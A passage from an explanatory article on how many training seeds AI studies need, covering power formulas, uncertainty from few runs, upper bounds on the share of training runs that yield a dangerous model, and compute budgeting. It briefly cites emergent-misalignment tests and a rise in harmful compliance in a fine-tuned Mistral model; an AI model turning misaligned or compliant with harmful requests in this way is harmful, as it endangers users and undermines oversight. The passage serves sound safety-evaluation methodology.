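*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, suggests attributing a difference between two single runs to something other than the seed only if it exceeds 2.77 ($1.96\sqrt2$) standard deviations. Here that threshold is 9.5 points, and only about one pair of recipes in twenty would truly differ by that much.

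With more runs, a study can detect smaller differences. To find a true difference $\Delta$ between two groups of independent runs, each group needs about

$$n=2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The two $z$ values add up to 2.80 for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma=3.44$, a difference of 5 points takes 8 base models per recipe and a difference of 2 points takes 47. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning with a standard deviation of 5 points, and gets 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. It also warns that $\sigma$ must come from separate training runs. The variation between repeated tests of one model answers a different question and usually leads to a number that is too small.

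A claim about a large effect needs far fewer runs. Two or three are enough to establish the direction of an effect as large as the 23-point rise in compliance that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found in Mistral.

Showing that a method has no effect takes more runs. A difference may fail to reach significance only because the study was too small, so the whole confidence interval has to lie within some harmless margin. With $\sigma$ = 3.44 and a margin of ±2 points, an 80% chance of showing this for two truly identical recipes requires about 51 base models per recipe.

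Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. A developer who wants to compare two methods of safety training can apply both to every base model. Any effect that a base model has equally on both results then cancels in the comparison, and only the effects that differ between the methods remain. *Memory or a Clock?* similarly pairs its runs by training both of its architectures with the same 30 seeds. The number of pairs needed depends on the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, which the developer has to measure. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds for this.

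Common practice falls well short of this. Zhou and colleagues cite Bethard's review of 85 language-processing papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed.

### What a few seeds can tell

All these calculations need an estimate of the spread between runs, and an estimate from only a few runs is poor. The values in the table are for scores assumed to be normally distributed. One column gives the average gap between the highest and lowest score, in units of the true standard deviation. The other columns are multiples of the standard deviation estimated from the runs.

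| Runs | Average range | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.45 to 32 | ± 9.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.52 to 6.3 | ± 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 | ± 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.69 to 1.8 | ± 0.7 |
| 30 | 4.1 | 0.80 to 1.3 | ± 0.4 |

A range can grow but never shrink as a study adds runs, because a new score either falls inside it or extends it. Ranges from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable. The nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues found with five seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, while the same range from thirty seeds would suggest 2.2. Their range was the widest of 20, so 3.9 is probably too high. Studies can avoid the problem of comparing ranges by reporting the standard deviation and the individual scores.

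Two runs give almost no information about the spread, which is one reason two-seed tests of emergent misalignment can't show how much the effect varies. Three runs give a better but still imprecise estimate. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Its accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They calculated that detecting the largest effect in their study, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per group. But their 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and repeating the calculation with those two values gives anything from 3 seeds to about 400.

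The same three models varied little in other respects. All three reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the outcome it measures as well as on the training method. An estimate from one setting also may not hold in another. In the speech study, detecting one difference took five seeds in the 460-hour setting but only one in the 960-hour setting.

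### Rare failures

A standard deviation also describes those three accuracy scores poorly, because two are almost identical and one is nearly 8 points lower. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that about one run in three goes wrong this way. If so, all three runs in a set would look fine about 30% of the time.

This is a problem for safety, where the rare bad run may matter more than the average one. If a fraction $p$ of runs produces a dangerous model, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ when every run looks safe:

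$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After three training runs, all safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that end badly is 63%. After five safe runs it is 45%. Reducing it to 5% takes 59 runs, all safe, and reducing it to 1% takes 299. Five runs may be enough to estimate an average to within a few points, but even if all five are safe, they can't rule out that a third of all runs end badly.

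Generating a response takes much less compute than a training run, so researchers can set a far tighter limit on the rate of rare failures within a single model than across training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked 1,000 reasoning traces from an unmodified model and found none in Greek, which puts the upper limit for that model at 0.3%. This limit applies only to the kind of prompts tested and does not extend to the next training run.

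An average may also hide a severe failure in one category. In the same study, changing the seed cut a model's success rate on logic problems whose answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, without changing its results on the other two kinds of problem. A safety score averaged over dozens of categories could hide a similar drop, so studies of repeated runs should report each category separately.

### Paying for more runs

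For Chang and colleagues, pretraining a base model took about 23 times as much compute as fine-tuning and testing an assistant. When fine-tunes are this cheap, it pays to make several from each base model, even though they are worth less than new pretraining runs. Write $c_B$ for the cost of a base model and $c_F$ for the cost of a fine-tune. A standard result from survey sampling gives the most economical number of fine-tunes per base model:

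$$F^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_B}{c_F}\cdot\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

With the figures above, this is between three and four. Nine base models with three fine-tunes each would reduce the error to 1 point using about 7,600 GPU-hours, compared with 9,300 for twelve base models with one fine-tune each.

Either budget is modest for a model with 1 billion parameters, but most developers of large models could not afford the same number of runs. A common compromise is to repeat only a small version of the experiment. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which proposes a new architecture for language models, calls repeated pretraining at every scale prohibitively expensive and uses three seeds in one small setting. The new architecture beat all three alternatives there with p-values below 0.005, because the differences were large compared with the spread between seeds. This is good evidence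 for that setting, but the spread could differ in larger models.

Developers can reduce the compute that other researchers need by releasing several checkpoints from separate runs. The 75 base models that Ai2 released would have taken Chang and colleagues about 56,000 GPU-hours to pretrain, roughly five times the compute of their entire project. Chang and colleagues also released their fine-tuned models and the judge's label for every prompt, so others can study the differences between runs without training any models.

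The argument for repeating training runs is weaker for a company that pretrains one very large model and sells access to it. Its customers use that model, and they would learn little about their own risk from tests of a second one that nobody deploys. The company would have to pay for another full pretraining run, mainly to help others learn whether its data or its methods are responsible for the model's safety.

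Releasing extra fine-tunes of the same base model is cheaper. At the costs above, each costs about 4% as much as pretraining. Outsiders could then measure how much the last stages of training vary, but not the effect of the pretraining run. They could also check whether an attack on one version works on the others.
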